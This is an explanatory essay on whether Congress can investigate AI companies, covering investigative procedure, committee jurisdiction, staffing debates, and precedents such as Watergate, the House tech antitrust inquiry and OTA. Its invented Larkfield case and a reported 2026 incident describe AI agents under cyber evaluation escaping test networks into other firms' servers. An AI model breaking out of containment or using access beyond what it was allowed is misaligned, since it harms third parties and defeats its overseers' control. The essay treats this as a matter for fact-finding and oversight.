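# Can Congress investigate AI companies competently? Staff, outside experts and the record of technical inquiries

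## How Congress investigates a company, and what an AI inquiry adds

A congressional investigation is an inquiry by the US House of Representatives or the Senate, nearly always through a committee, into a matter on which Congress could pass a law. The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that it comes with the power to legislate. Courts have since been reluctant to question a committee's reasons for investigating. Committees usually investigate federal agencies, but they can also investigate companies. A committee can find out what a company did and propose a law in response, but it may not act as a court or convict anyone.

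When Congress investigates an artificial intelligence (AI) company, establishing what happened may be the hard part. The facts in dispute can lie in a firewall setting, or in a record of thousands of commands that a program ran overnight. Whether Congress can handle such material depends on its ability to do technical fact-finding, which means establishing from records, tests and testimony what a system did and why, as distinct from judging policy or blame. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm, includes a classification by the scholar Kenneth Lowande, who divides the contents of oversight reports into findings about past events, evaluations of those events, predictions and recommendations. Technical fact-finding supplies the findings, and the other three depend on them.

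### The course of an investigation

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that the threshold for starting a congressional investigation is minimal. A news story, a whistleblower or a voter's complaint can be enough if a committee chair wants to pursue it. A company that objects to the scope or deadline can usually only negotiate with committee staff, and the chair largely decides the outcome.

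The chair's staff then send a letter with questions, a list of requested documents and a deadline. The letter has no legal force, but most recipients answer it. David Rapallo, a law professor at Georgetown, gives an example in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (2026). A House committee spent two years investigating drug prices and obtained 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without a subpoena, which is a binding order to testify or produce documents.

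Staff read what arrives and talk to people, mostly in private. Some of these conversations are informal briefings, and others are depositions, which are sworn interviews, usually with a transcript. Under recent House rules, a committee's lawyers can take a deposition with no member of Congress in the room, the two parties get equal time for questions, and the witness may bring a lawyer. The Congressional Research Service notes in its manual that witnesses may be more candid in depositions, and that staff can learn who has useful information before calling anyone to a public hearing. Lying to committee staff can be a crime even when the witness is not under oath. The manual also describes informal contacts and voluntary compliance as "the unseen but predominant components of congressional investigations."

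If the company stalls, the committee may issue a subpoena. Subpoenas are fairly rare, and if the company refuses outright to comply, the committee needs prosecutors or a court to enforce one. Some subpoenas are friendly, because a company willing to cooperate may want legal cover for handing over confidential material.

Public hearings, the part of an investigation most people see, come late. The Levin Center at Wayne State University's law school offers *Online tutorials* for congressional investigators that even put writing up the results before holding the hearing. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that trains congressional staff, warns them in its *Do's and Don'ts of an Oversight Hearing* that hearings tend to be "blunt" instruments, because each member arrives with questions from a different set of aides. A hearing is therefore better for putting a technical fact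 on the record than for discovering one. For detailed or technical matters, the Congressional Research Service suggests sending witnesses the questions in advance, which leaves them less room to be vague.

An investigation normally ends with a written report, months or more than a year after it began. The Senate inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis took two years and produced four hearings and a 639-page report, which the panel's leaders from both parties worked on together. POGO's *Congressional Oversight Investigations Primer* presents that as a model and calls the drift toward separate majority and minority reports on one investigation regrettable. Sometimes committees never return to a topic after the hearing, according to POGO's *7 Ways Congress Should Sharpen Its Oversight in 2026*.

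### Who does the work, and who controls it

Members of Congress choose the subject, question witnesses in public and vote. Staff do most of the other work. Personal staff work for a single member and spend much of their time on constituents, so an investigation falls mainly to committee staff. The chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) hire their committee staff separately. A chief counsel, who is a lawyer and often a career investigator, usually directs the inquiry and may question witnesses. Elise Bean, for example, worked for Senator Carl Levin for nearly thirty years, first as an investigator and later as staff director and chief counsel of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (Levin and Bean, 2021).

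Committees can also call on nonpartisan support agencies that work for Congress. The Congressional Research Service answers questions of law and policy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs and has a large investigative staff. Its science and technology team, set up in 2019, has written several reports on AI. Committees can bring in outside experts too, including consultants on contract, academics, and specialists on loan from federal agencies such as the FBI. Congress gave committees general authority to hire consultants in 1970.

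Borrowing staff matters most to a select committee, which a chamber creates by resolution for a particular task. Unlike a standing committee, which is permanent and has a fixed subject area, a select committee of this kind often has to assemble specialist staff from scratch. It also has limited time, since its mandate lapses at the end of the two-year Congress unless the chamber renews it.

The party with the most seats in a chamber holds the committee chairs, and so controls how these powers are used. In the House, the vast majority of committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone. Rapallo traces that practice to the Republican majority that took over in 1995, and to Representative Dan Burton, who issued more than 1,000 subpoenas on his own authority. The Senate has been more cautious, and only its Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and that committee's investigations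 subcommittee let a chair issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent.

The minority can propose a subpoena and force a vote, which it will normally lose. Without the chair's approval, it can still invite some hearing witnesses, ask GAO to investigate, cultivate whistleblowers, publish its own report and write letters. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to several technology companies in December 2025 about data centers and electricity bills. Like a letter from a chair, hers did not legally oblige the companies to do anything. But a chair can follow up with a subpoena, and that power passes to the other party whenever control of the chamber does.

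### Why AI belongs to many committees at once

House and Senate rules divide work among standing committees by broad subject, such as commerce, armed services or the courts, rather than by company, and no standing committee has sole responsibility for AI. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a guide for congressional staff that lists fifteen committees responsible for part of the subject, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The list omits the House education committee and the House select committee on China, although MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions AI inquiries or hearings by both.

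Several congressional committees can have a claim to investigate the same AI incident. If an AI program breaks into another company's computers, the homeland security committees can treat it as a cyber defense matter. Senate Commerce and House Science oversee the federal agency that writes technical standards for AI. The two Judiciary committees oversee the Justice Department, which would decide whether anyone had committed a crime. If military systems were involved, the Armed Services committees would want a say too.

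Spreading oversight across many committees creates problems. A committee cannot compel evidence on matters outside its assigned subject, so a company can contest a subpoena on that ground. Committees also share information poorly. A House panel complained in the early 1970s that they seldom shared findings in time to be useful, and the Congressional Research Service still describes coordination as a persistent challenge. Nor does knowledge build up in one place. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counted at least ten AI hearings before eight committees or subcommittees in roughly four months of 2023, and called for a dedicated technology committee in each chamber, with expert staff.

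Congress can get around limits on committee jurisdiction, though this does not add engineers to the staff. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform may investigate any matter, regardless of which committee normally handles it. A chamber can also pass a resolution creating a select committee with whatever jurisdiction it chooses.

### Four tasks, and one invented case

A technically competent committee knows which records to ask for, can read them, can test the company's explanation, and can write findings that survive expert review. Suppose, for example, that a company called Larkfield is testing the hacking skills of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. During the test, the agent is found inside another firm's server. A committee chair writes to ask how it got there, and Larkfield's lawyers reply that the test system "was isolated."

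That could mean several things. The machines may have had no route to the internet at all, a firewall may have blocked outgoing traffic except to a few approved addresses, or company policy may have required isolation, whether or not the machines were actually isolated that night. POGO advises investigators to begin with open-ended factual questions rather than a hypothesis to prove. Here, that means asking what the test machines could connect to, hour by hour.

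A broadly worded subpoena can be legally valid and still miss technical records. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organization on specified subjects, reasoning that a committee could hardly know in advance what the organization kept. But a demand for every document "concerning isolation" will bring in policies and slide decks, and may well miss the settings file, which few people at Larkfield think of as a document. Companies also delete logs on a schedule, so the committee has to tell Larkfield in its first letter to stop deleting them. Sometimes the hard part is learning that a record exists. The Senate Watergate committee found out about President Nixon's tapes because its staff followed up a remark by one witness, John Dean, and another official then confirmed that there was a recording system.

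For Larkfield, five kinds of record would do most of the work.

| Record | Supports "isolated" if | Refutes it if | Who must read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network settings on the day, with their history of changes | The settings blocked every outgoing connection | An exception left a route out, such as a server for downloading software | Engineer |
| Access logs | Logging ran throughout and contains no outside connection | The test machines reached an outside address | Engineer |
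| Agent transcripts: its instructions, its commands and the computer's replies | Every attempt to get out failed | A command sent to an outside server got a real reply | Both: the engineer for whether a command worked, the lawyer for what Larkfield told the agent to do |
| Staff messages | Staff checked the block before the test | Someone mentioned an open route beforehand | Both: the lawyer for who knew and when, the engineer for the shorthand |
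| Monitoring alerts | A working alarm reported nothing, or only blocked attempts | An alarm reported outside traffic | Both: the engineer for what set it off, the lawyer for who saw it and what they did |

Each is easy to misread or overlook. An empty log proves nothing if nobody had switched logging on. An agent may write that it has reached a server when the same transcript shows that the computer returned an error message. A staff message might read "egress open on the eval boxes again, will fix Monday," meaning that the test machines could send traffic out. That line could settle the matter, but a lawyer searching the archive for "isolated" or "internet" would miss it.

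Suppose the logs do contain an outside connection. Larkfield then changes its account to say that the settings were sound, but the agent found an unknown flaw in the software-download server and used it to get through. Alternatively, someone had left the server open. The log entries fit both explanations, but the history of the settings before the test might show which is right. An engineer could also rebuild the setup on a spare machine and see whether the supposed flaw works. The firm whose server the agent entered should have its own record of the connection, which Larkfield could not have edited. Deposing the person who configured the network is worthwhile only after these checks, with questions that a lawyer and an engineer have written together.

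Which explanation is correct matters for legislation. If a capable agent found a flaw that nobody knew about, Congress might consider limits on running such tests at all. If somebody left access open by mistake, routine audits might be enough.

The last step is to write the findings. "Larkfield's system was not isolated" invites a dispute over what "isolated" means. A more defensible finding would be that from 9 p.m. until the test ended, the machines could reach the internet through a download server, that the settings had permitted this since January, and that one engineer had noted it in writing. An outside expert can check each part against a record. "Larkfield was reckless" may also be true, but it is an evaluation in Lowande's sense and needs its own argument.

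A lawyer could not handle any row of the table alone. This is partly because of the example. If the dispute had been about when Larkfield's chief executive learned of the break-in, a good chief counsel would hardly have needed an engineer. But an AI inquiry will repeatedly face claims about what a system could do, or did.

### Where opinion divides

There are three main views about who should do this work. The first is that a select committee can manage all four tasks if it hires an experienced chief counsel and borrows the right experts. The second is that Congress first needs permanent technical staff, because without them a committee cannot tell good experts from bad ones or check what they report. The third is that a body outside Congress, with its own engineers, should find the facts, and that members should start from its findings when they judge policy and blame.

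Much of the disagreement is about facts. How much technical expertise does Congress already have, and how independent is it of the companies? Did earlier inquiries that relied on experts get the technical facts right? Can a committee obtain logs and transcripts from an AI company that doesn't want to hand them over? In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. What Congress managed to learn about that breach is relevant to all three views.

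## The view that a select committee with hired counsel and experts can do it

On this view, members of Congress can investigate AI companies without being AI experts, just as they vote on warships without being naval architects and write drug-approval law without being pharmacologists. The members choose what to investigate and judge the findings. A good chief counsel with time, documents and a few borrowed experts can learn a hard subject well enough to get the facts right.

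Trial lawyers regularly learn enough about a technical subject to question experts on it. A lawyer who takes a case about a defective heart valve may know nothing about metal fatigue at the start, and a year later she is cross-examining the engineer who designed the valve. She only has to understand one valve and one factory. In the case of Larkfield, the invented company whose AI agent turned up inside another firm's server, the committee's chief counsel would have to learn how one test network worked on one night, who could change its settings, and what each log recorded. She would not have to learn how companies train AI models, and a patient engineer could probably teach her the rest in a few weeks.

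Borrowing experts may work better than employing them permanently. Congress can't match what AI companies pay, but a specialist who would never make a career on Capitol Hill might work there for six months. A committee can also choose experts to fit the case, such as a network engineer for a break-in or a statistician for a dispute over test scores. Lawyers can test how a witness knows something, a skill engineers often lack. If a company writes in a letter that a system "was isolated," an engineer may start thinking about firewalls, while a cross-examiner will ask who checked, when, and how the letter's author knows.

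The comparison with a trial does make committees look better than they are. In court, the other side hires its own experts and cross-examines yours, and a judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unsound. In a committee, the chair picks most of the witnesses, the company has no right to question them, and nobody rules on their methods. A select committee could make up for some of this by giving the minority its own counsel and expert, who would have the motive and the means to find mistakes. Whether that happens depends on the resolution that creates the committee.

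### The proposals of late 2026

On September 29, 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. He argued that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026).

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the Senate's two party leaders for much the same thing, to begin with the new Congress. His office's announcement, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, describes a committee with subpoena power and bipartisan membership and leadership that would end by recommending legislation. The announcement does not mention staff, but it lists a great many subjects: national security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure, energy, and how to keep the American lead in AI.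 A committee with that list would be studying a technology. It could also investigate a single company's conduct, but it would have a hard time spending half a year on one set of logs.

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea again on November 19, after the midterm elections, in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He asked them to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace with AI, working alongside the existing committees. The letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), does not specify the committee's membership, staff or subpoena powers. He also wrote that the committee would keep constant attention on AI, "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust." Politicians normally make such appeals to their party's leaders, but lawyers for a company under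 investigation would quote this one, and it conflicts with the idea of a committee whose technical findings both parties accept.

Van Hollen replied on November 23 with a plan for a joint committee, meaning one with members from both chambers. The committee would be bipartisan, hear from a range of experts and develop legislation (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Van Hollen assigned oversight of the AI industry to the existing committees, which he wanted to strengthen. He also called for the return of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the advisory body on technology that Congress closed in 1995. So he does not seem to expect the new committee to do most of the investigating.

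About a week later the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a joint select committee with a narrower purpose. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* is about automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The think tank considers the danger urgent enough that Congress should act decisively.

A joint committee takes longer to set up because the House and Senate have to agree on the terms. The Senate can create its own select committee by resolution, but ending debate on a contested resolution normally takes 60 votes, and Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. They would probably need some Republican votes, so Republicans could bargain over staff and subpoenas. They might ask for Gallego's bipartisan leadership in return. If both leaders then had to sign every subpoena, either party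 could block subpoenas to a company it liked.

The argument for a select committee depends on the counsel and experts it would hire, yet these plans are vaguest about the resources it would get. A resolution could set a budget for consultants, let the committee borrow engineers from federal agencies, and guarantee the minority a share of the staff. But "resources" could also mean only a press office, which would not help the committee find facts.

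### Why not use the committees that already exist?

In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set rules for AI quickly, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs of the standing committees.

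The objection to a new committee is mostly practical. Existing committees have subpoena power, lawyers and offices. A new one has to be approved by a vote, negotiate a budget, hire people and get some of them security clearances, and then it may spend its first months arguing with other committees about who investigates what. These delays make the investigation harder because companies delete logs and engineers change jobs in the meantime.

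Existing committees can also work together without Congress creating a new one. In November 2026, the House Intelligence and Foreign Affairs committees and the House select committee on China were planning to jointly interview Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the interview for December 1 and a session with the company's top lawyer for the next day. But the lawmakers' questions were about export controls and Huang's reinstatement as chief executive, and both are mainly about what people knew and decided.

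A select committee can put all its staff on one set of events for a year, while a standing committee also has to deal with budgets, nominations and a dozen other subjects. This is a better reason to create one than the number of existing committees that share the subject of AI, which supporters can also cite. That overlap is why the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators who published a plan for AI policy in 2024, worked alongside the committees. It is a good reason to coordinate legislation, but a weaker one to set up a committee to investigate a single incident, which the House oversight committee could take on.

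### How the Watergate committee worked

The best-known example of such a committee is the Senate Watergate committee. In June 1972 police arrested five men, including the security coordinator of President Nixon's re-election campaign, inside the Democratic Party's national offices in the Watergate complex in Washington. The burglars and their handlers were convicted the following January, but the trial did not establish who had sent them. On February 7, 1973, the Senate voted 77–0 for Senate Resolution 60, which created the committee, formally named the Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities.

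The committee had four Democrats and three Republicans, all of them lawyers. It had subpoena power and an initial budget of $500,000, which the Senate later increased. Republicans proposed amendments to give the parties equal numbers on the committee and to extend the inquiry to earlier presidential elections, but the Democratic majority voted them down. Senator Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat and former judge, chaired the committee, and Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, was vice chair.

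Ervin hired Samuel Dash as chief counsel. Dash taught law at Georgetown and had been district attorney of Philadelphia. He also knew something about recording equipment, having led a national study of wiretapping in the 1950s. An electrical engineer wrote the part on the devices for the study, which was published as *The Eavesdroppers*. Baker chose Fred Thompson as counsel for the Republicans. Thompson was 30, a former federal prosecutor who had worked on Baker's last campaign. The staff under them grew to well over fifty people, including lawyers, investigators, researchers and clerks.

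Dash ran the inquiry much as a prosecutor builds a conspiracy case. Staff questioned people in private first, starting with minor figures, and used what they learned to prepare for the more important witnesses. Dash met secretly with John Dean, the White House counsel whom Nixon had fired in April, before Dean testified in public. When the televised hearings opened on May 17, fourteen weeks after the vote, the first witness was the campaign's office manager, who explained who reported to whom. The arresting officers and one of the burglars followed. The president's closest aides didn't testify until July, when senators and viewers knew enough to follow their answers.

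The staff kept track of the evidence with a computer at the Library of Congress, a novelty for a congressional investigation. They entered summaries of testimony, interviews and documents, indexed by person, date and subject, so a lawyer preparing to question a witness could find what everyone else had said about the same meeting. This is a simpler use of technology than analyzing a system's behavior, but an inquiry with many witnesses and contradictory stories needs it.

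The method's great success came in an untelevised staff interview. Dash's staff had listed aides who worked closely with the main figures and might have seen something useful. One was Alexander Butterfield, who had managed the president's daily schedule and paperwork. On July 13, 1973, a few staff members from both parties interviewed him. Scott Armstrong, an investigator for the Democrats, showed him a remarkably detailed account of Nixon's conversations with Dean that had come from the White House, and asked where the detail could have come from. Butterfield didn't answer directly.

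Hours into the interview, Donald Sanders, a Republican staff lawyer and former FBI agent, took his turn questioning Butterfield. Dean had told the committee that he once suspected Nixon of recording him, because the president had gone to a corner of the room and lowered his voice. Sanders asked whether Dean could have been right, and Butterfield described the taping system. He repeated his account in public the following Monday, when Thompson questioned him.

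The investigators in that room needed a list of the right people, a document that looked too good, a memory for an odd remark in earlier testimony, and the patience to keep asking. They didn't need to know how a tape recorder works. The case for hired counsel seems strongest here, since good investigators are supposed to excel at this kind of work. An AI inquiry could depend on a similar discovery. For example, a junior engineer might mention in passing that a second monitoring system had recorded the whole night.

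Thompson recounts in his memoir, *At That Point in Time* (1975), that before Butterfield testified in public, he telephoned Nixon's lawyer to say that the committee knew about the tapes. He thought it fair that the White House should know, but his call gave the people under investigation advance notice of the most important evidence in the case. With two days' notice, an AI company's engineers would have enough time to delete its logs.

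### What the Watergate comparison leaves out

The committee had a lot of help. The FBI had already interviewed many of the people involved, reporters had publicly traced much of the money, and a federal judge, John Sirica, was threatening the burglars with long sentences. In March 1973, one of them wrote to Sirica that witnesses had lied at the trial. A special prosecutor began investigating in May. Dash's team did fine work, but it started with evidence others had gathered, and some of its best witnesses talked because they were afraid of prison.

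More important, the facts in dispute were about people, such as who approved the break-in, who paid the burglars to keep quiet, and what the president knew. Lawyers routinely work on questions like these. They compare two accounts of a meeting, look for the person who kept notes, and offer a frightened subordinate immunity in return for testimony. The committee's final report, published in the summer of 1974, has more than 1,200 pages and is full of material of this kind.

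Some of that carries over to AI, since Larkfield's staff can be questioned like anyone else. But the agent itself is a poor witness, because its explanation of why it ran a command may have little to do with what produced the command. Investigators can't bind it with an oath or use an immunity deal to get it to say more. They have to reconstruct its behavior from records and tests, and Dash's staff offers no model for that part of the job.

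### The 18½-minute gap

Watergate produced one hard technical dispute, though the select committee did not resolve it. In November 1973 Nixon's lawyers told Judge Sirica that one of the subpoenaed tapes had a gap of about 18½ minutes. The gap, filled by a buzz, was in a conversation between Nixon and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, three days after the burglars' arrest. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, testified that she had pressed the wrong key while reaching for the telephone, with her foot still on the machine's pedal, and might have erased about five minutes.

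The White House and the special prosecutor agreed on six specialists to examine the Watergate tapes, and Judge John Sirica appointed them as advisers to the court. Because both sides had helped choose the panel, neither could easily dismiss its members as partisans. Richard Bolt, an acoustics expert, chaired it. The other members came from places such as Bell Laboratories and the University of Utah, and together they knew about speech, magnetic recording and signal processing.

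The panel examined the original tape and the recorder Woods had used, a Uher 5000. When a tape machine starts or stops recording, its heads leave small magnetic marks. The experts made those marks visible with a fluid containing magnetic particles, measured the electrical signals at the same places, and compared the results with test tapes they had made on the machine. In January 1974 they told Sirica that the gap contained at least five separate erasures, perhaps as many as nine, and that someone had to operate the recorder's keys by hand to make them. They concluded that the Uher had almost certainly made the erasures and that there had probably been speech underneath, which they knew of no way to recover.

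These findings made a single accidental key press very hard to believe. The experts could tell that a switch had been moved but not who had moved it, and they did not claim to know whether that person had meant to destroy evidence.

White House lawyers questioned the panel's members in court, and outside specialists soon raised objections too. The most serious criticism concerned a failing part in the recorder's power supply. Some critics argued that it could have made the machine cut out and restart by itself, leaving similar marks without anyone pressing the keys. The panel had replaced the part during its work, so nobody could retest the machine in its original condition. In its final report, at the end of May 1974, the panel considered this explanation and rejected it because a power fault would not account for the marks that the keys left. That answer seems persuasive, since the critics'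 theory has to explain the particular pattern on the tape and not just a machine that stops and starts. Still, the panel could have defended its conclusion more easily if it had left the part alone or documented its behavior more fully before replacing it.

Sirica sent the matter to a grand jury, but prosecutors never charged anyone with the erasure. In 2003 the National Archives gave up trying to recover the sound.

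The episode shows that outside specialists can do this work. Six borrowed experts, none of whom worked for Congress, answered a difficult question about a machine in about two months, and their answer held up. But they worked for a judge, with the agreement of both sides, and they had the original tape and the actual machine. A single consultant hired by a committee chair and given copies of whatever the company chose to send would be working under different conditions.

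A committee could copy the judge's method. The majority's and minority's counsel could each name experts, perhaps with the company's agreement, and the committee could give them all the same evidence and publish their report unedited. Evidence would be easier to preserve in an AI case, because investigators can copy a log file exactly and leave the original untouched. Reproducing the incident would be harder. An AI agent given the same instructions twice may act differently each time, so a failure to reproduce the incident proves little. The experts would need to run the test many times on the version of the model that the company was using that night, with the same tools and network settings. If the company has since changed any of these, the experts would have the same problem as investigators testing a machine after a part has been replaced.

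### The House inquiry into four technology companies

A more recent investigation is closer to the AI case because it concerned technology companies and relied on specialists from the start. In June 2019 the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, chaired by Rhode Island Democrat David Cicilline, began to examine whether Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were abusing their power in digital markets. Because the subcommittee was part of a standing committee, the investigation also supports the view that Congress doesn't need a new committee.

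Cicilline's staff was small, but it knew the subject. Slade Bond was chief counsel, and the lawyers under him included Lina Khan, who had written an influential law review article on Amazon's market power in 2017 and later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Anna Lenhart, a technologist on a fellowship, also helped the subcommittee. The staff knew before they began which documents a company would write when it was worried about a competitor.

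Over sixteen months they collected nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors, customers and former employees. Sixty antitrust experts contributed 38 written submissions. The subcommittee held seven hearings, including one in July 2020 at which the chief executives of all four companies testified together by video. In October 2020 the majority staff published a report of about 450 pages.

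Most of the useful evidence came from documents. In a 2012 exchange, Facebook's finance chief asked Mark Zuckerberg why he wanted to buy small rivals such as Instagram and suggested some possible reasons, including to "neutralize a potential competitor." Zuckerberg replied that it was a combination of that and improving Facebook's own product. Investigators needed a lawyer who knew that a buyer's motives matter in antitrust law and who asked for the right emails, but they didn't need an engineer to interpret them.

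The inquiry did not stay bipartisan to the end, and Republicans did not sign the staff report. But Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, agreed with much of its account of how the companies behaved and objected mainly to some of the remedies. This was a better result than it sounds, because members who disagreed about what to do could still accept many of the same facts.

Later court cases offer a rough check on the staff's conclusions. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, much as the report had argued. In November 2025 another judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had failed to show that Meta, Facebook's parent company, held a monopoly in social networking. That ruling concerned the market in 2025, after the rise of TikTok, so it doesn't show that the staff were wrong in 2020. On the whole the inquiry did well at establishing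 what the companies had done in their markets and why, but turning its findings into law was harder. Van Hollen's plan of November 2026 still presents the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which grew out of this work, as a bill that deserves full consideration in the Senate.

The subcommittee had much less evidence about what the companies' software did. In July 2019 an Amazon lawyer, Nate Sutton, told it that Amazon did not use individual sellers' data to develop competing products, and that its search rankings did not favor the company's own goods. Logs of which employees opened which databases, and tests of how the ranking program sorted results, could have largely settled these claims.

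Instead, the answers came out piece by piece. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported, from interviews with former employees, that Amazon staff had used sellers' data to develop products. That July Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told the subcommittee that Amazon had a policy against this but he couldn't guarantee that nobody had ever broken it. Evidence on how Amazon ranked products came in October 2021, a year after the staff report, when The Markup, a news organization that specializes in data analysis, published the results of thousands of popular searches on Amazon's site. It found that the company often placed its own brands above competitors with better ratings. In March 2022 five Judiciary Committee members from both parties asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon had misled Congress. They complained that the company had refused to hand over the evidence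 behind its denials. Amazon said it had told the truth.

In 2019, a committee with subpoena power and excellent antitrust lawyers asked about Amazon's search rankings, and two years later reporters with a computer program gave a better answer. The committee's staff could have commissioned the same test. They would have needed someone who knew how to design it, but no secret documents, because anyone can search Amazon and record the results. Outsiders can't repeat an AI company's internal experiments this way. If Larkfield's agent escaped from a private test network, the committee's experts will have to work from what Larkfield recorded and still has.

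## The view that Congress first needs permanent technical staff

Suppose the committee investigating Larkfield hires two network engineers, and they disagree about the logs. One thinks the agent found an unknown flaw in the software-download server, and the other thinks somebody left the server open. The chief counsel could cross-examine both of them for a day and still not know which one understands the logs. People who favor permanent technical staff see this as the weakness of relying on outside experts, and they want Congress to hire technically trained permanent staff first.

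The engineers on a temporary team also spend months learning what an AI company records and what terms its staff use, and they go back to their old jobs when the committee's mandate ends. Staff in a permanent office would know what the company told Congress two years earlier, which helps when the company later gives a different account.

Kevin Kosar, a former Congressional Research Service (CRS) employee now at the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, says Congress needs a broker who can "help legislators understand what they're not being told" by lobbyists (Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*). He doesn't expect such staff to be at the cutting edge of AI, only to know a good deal more than the average legislator. Before GAO expanded its science team, Zach Graves, another longtime advocate, complained that outside academics largely drove its technology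 studies, whereas OTA's in-house experts had written theirs after consulting several industry groups (R Street Institute's *Congress’ Facebook ignorance triggers calls to revive technology agency*).

A November 2023 Brennan Center report cites a study of congressional staff in which even the most ideological staffers trusted Congress's support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. A new majority would probably accept a finding about Larkfield's firewall more readily from such an agency than from the previous chair's consultant.

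The Brennan Center's main example of poor oversight is the "virtual fence" of cameras, radars and sensors that Boeing built on the Mexican border. Congress spent nearly $1 billion on it between 2005 and 2011, although signs of technical trouble had appeared by 2007. The center says nobody seems to have raised them in oversight, and that Congress relied on Boeing's assurance that the technology was proven. But GAO told House members in October 2007 that software problems had delayed the first stretch of the fence. Congress's permanent staff at GAO had therefore found the trouble, and Congress kept paying for years. The example shows the danger of believing a contractor but is weak evidence that more staff would have changed the outcome.

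### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress has tried having permanent technical staff before. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took their scientific advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as its own source of advice.

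A board of twelve members of Congress, three from each party in each chamber, governed OTA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The chair of any committee could request a study, either on their own or on behalf of the ranking member or a majority of the committee. The board and OTA's director could also start one. In practice, OTA's staff often suggested a subject to a committee, which then requested a study of it, according to Warner (1984), *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*. That paper, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, is critical of OTA but is also one of the better descriptions of how it operated.

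After the board approved a study, a small team from the permanent staff, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, took charge. The team contracted out much of the research to people in industry and universities. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 engineers, scientists and representatives of interested groups met about three times to criticize the work, and as many as 75 to 100 outsiders might review a draft. The team could reject their criticisms, but OTA's director and then the board received a memo listing the major ones and OTA's replies.

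In the mid-1980s the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 145 permanent staff and finished 15 to 20 full reports a year. A full report ran to 200 or 300 pages, took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average. The reports laid out options and their likely effects without telling Congress which to choose. Over its lifetime OTA produced about 750 publications, many of them shorter than a full report. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995.

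This procedure could help the two engineers who disagree about Larkfield. Both could sit on the panel, and someone who understood them both would write down exactly where they differed and what evidence would settle it. But the procedure takes eighteen months, so it is better suited to a question such as how AI companies should isolate their tests than to the question of what one agent did on one night.

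### The missile defense studies

OTA's most bitter dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. In 1983 OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee who became secretary of defense three decades later, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could provide such a shield. Two senators, Republican Larry Pressler and Democrat Paul Tsongas, asked for his findings in time for a hearing in April 1984.

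Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, was scathing about the prospects for beam weapons. OTA's director read long passages to the senators, including the judgment that neither the public nor policymakers should count on such weapons to stop a missile attack. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors."

Warner considered Carter a known skeptic and thought the paper gave away classified material. He also objected that OTA's board had never approved it. Background papers didn't need board approval, and this one cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend alone. But many people took it for OTA's official verdict. The complaint about procedure is fair, since OTA had skipped the checks that normally protected it from charges of bias. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper's substance, and they praised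 it and advised him not to withdraw it. In his paper, Warner described them as unsympathetic to missile defense too.

Congress asked OTA about the subject again in a spending law for fiscal 1986. It ordered a classified study, with a public version, of whether the system was feasible and could survive an attack, and it specifically asked about the software. This time OTA used its full procedure. The 18-member advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) included executives from the defense contractors Hughes and McDonnell Douglas, people from the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the physicist Richard Garwin, a prominent critic. It also included Gerold Yonas, who had been the program's chief scientist, and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from the program's computing panel because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy.

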